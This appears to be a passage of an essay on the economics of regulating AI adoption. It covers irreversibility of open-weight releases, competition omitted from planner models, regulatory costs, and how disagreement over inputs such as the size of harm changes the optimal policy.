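People can also come to depend on a technology that its maker could easily switch off. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a commentary in The Namibian, Gans gives the example of social media, which many people now think harms children but which is too widespread for a simple remedy. In December 2025, Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major platforms, more than a decade after those platforms became part of teenage life. Callander argues that an industry's growing political power makes late correction even harder. Gans recommends small experiments and ways of making adoption easier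 to reverse.

Both errors can do harm that reversing the decision won't repair. People can die waiting for a delayed treatment, just as they can die from a dangerous product. But a government can stop further losses from a bad rule by repealing it, whereas nobody can stop the harm from an open-weight model by withdrawing it. This difference is a good reason for more caution about releasing the weights of the most capable models. It is a much weaker reason to delay a closed model, and hardly any reason to delay software that sorts a clinic's appointments.

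### What the models leave out

Most of these models have a single planner, so they leave out competition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that if a catastrophe would hurt every developer equally, whoever caused it, the shared loss has no effect on when each company releases its model, however large the loss is. This is because a developer does not escape the loss by letting a rival go first. A planner would therefore wait in cases where competing companies would not. Competition between countries also limits how long a planner can wait, which Gan represents only as a fixed deadline.

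The planner in these models is also unrealistically competent, because it can slow adoption by exactly the right amount without compliance costs, lobbying or regulatory capture. Real rules impose costs like those economists have measured for apps, drugs and medical devices, and an official may block the wrong product. Adding those costs to the models would make intervention less attractive.

Other omissions favour more caution. The models by Acemoglu and Lensman and by Gans cover how widely people use a technology, so they leave out harm during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Some workers who lose their jobs may also leave the labour market for good. *Too Fast to Adjust*, which models that problem, finds that the best speed of adoption is slower than the market would produce, and that better retraining would allow faster adoption.

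Even with a perfect model, the two sides would disagree about what to put into it.

| Input | Those who fear too little regulation | Those who fear too much |
|---|---|---|
| Chance and size of harm | A catastrophe is likely enough to plan for | Most AI poses ordinary, limited risks |
| Reversibility | Some mistakes would be final | Companies can fix or withdraw most products |
| How people learn | Tests can reveal dangers before release | Many dangers appear only in use |
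| What delay achieves | Time for safety research | Lost benefits, and little extra safety |
| Who enforces the rules | A regulator could set useful limits | Regulators will be slow, mistaken or captured |

The first input, the size of the damage, matters most in Gans's example. With damage of 4, reversible full adoption is worthwhile up to a 38.8 percent chance of harm. With damage of 40, the limit falls to 4.6 percent, and with damage of 400 it falls below half a percent. Two people can therefore apply the same formula correctly and reach opposite conclusions if one thinks of AI as a source of faulty software and the other thinks of it as a possible cause of mass death.

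Guerreiro and colleagues include this kind of disagreement in their model by assuming that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A tax on expected harm then fails to produce the right decisions, because the regulator would need to know what each developer privately believes. A compulsory trial doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require a regulator that the public trusts to read the results and that has the power to stop a release that fails.
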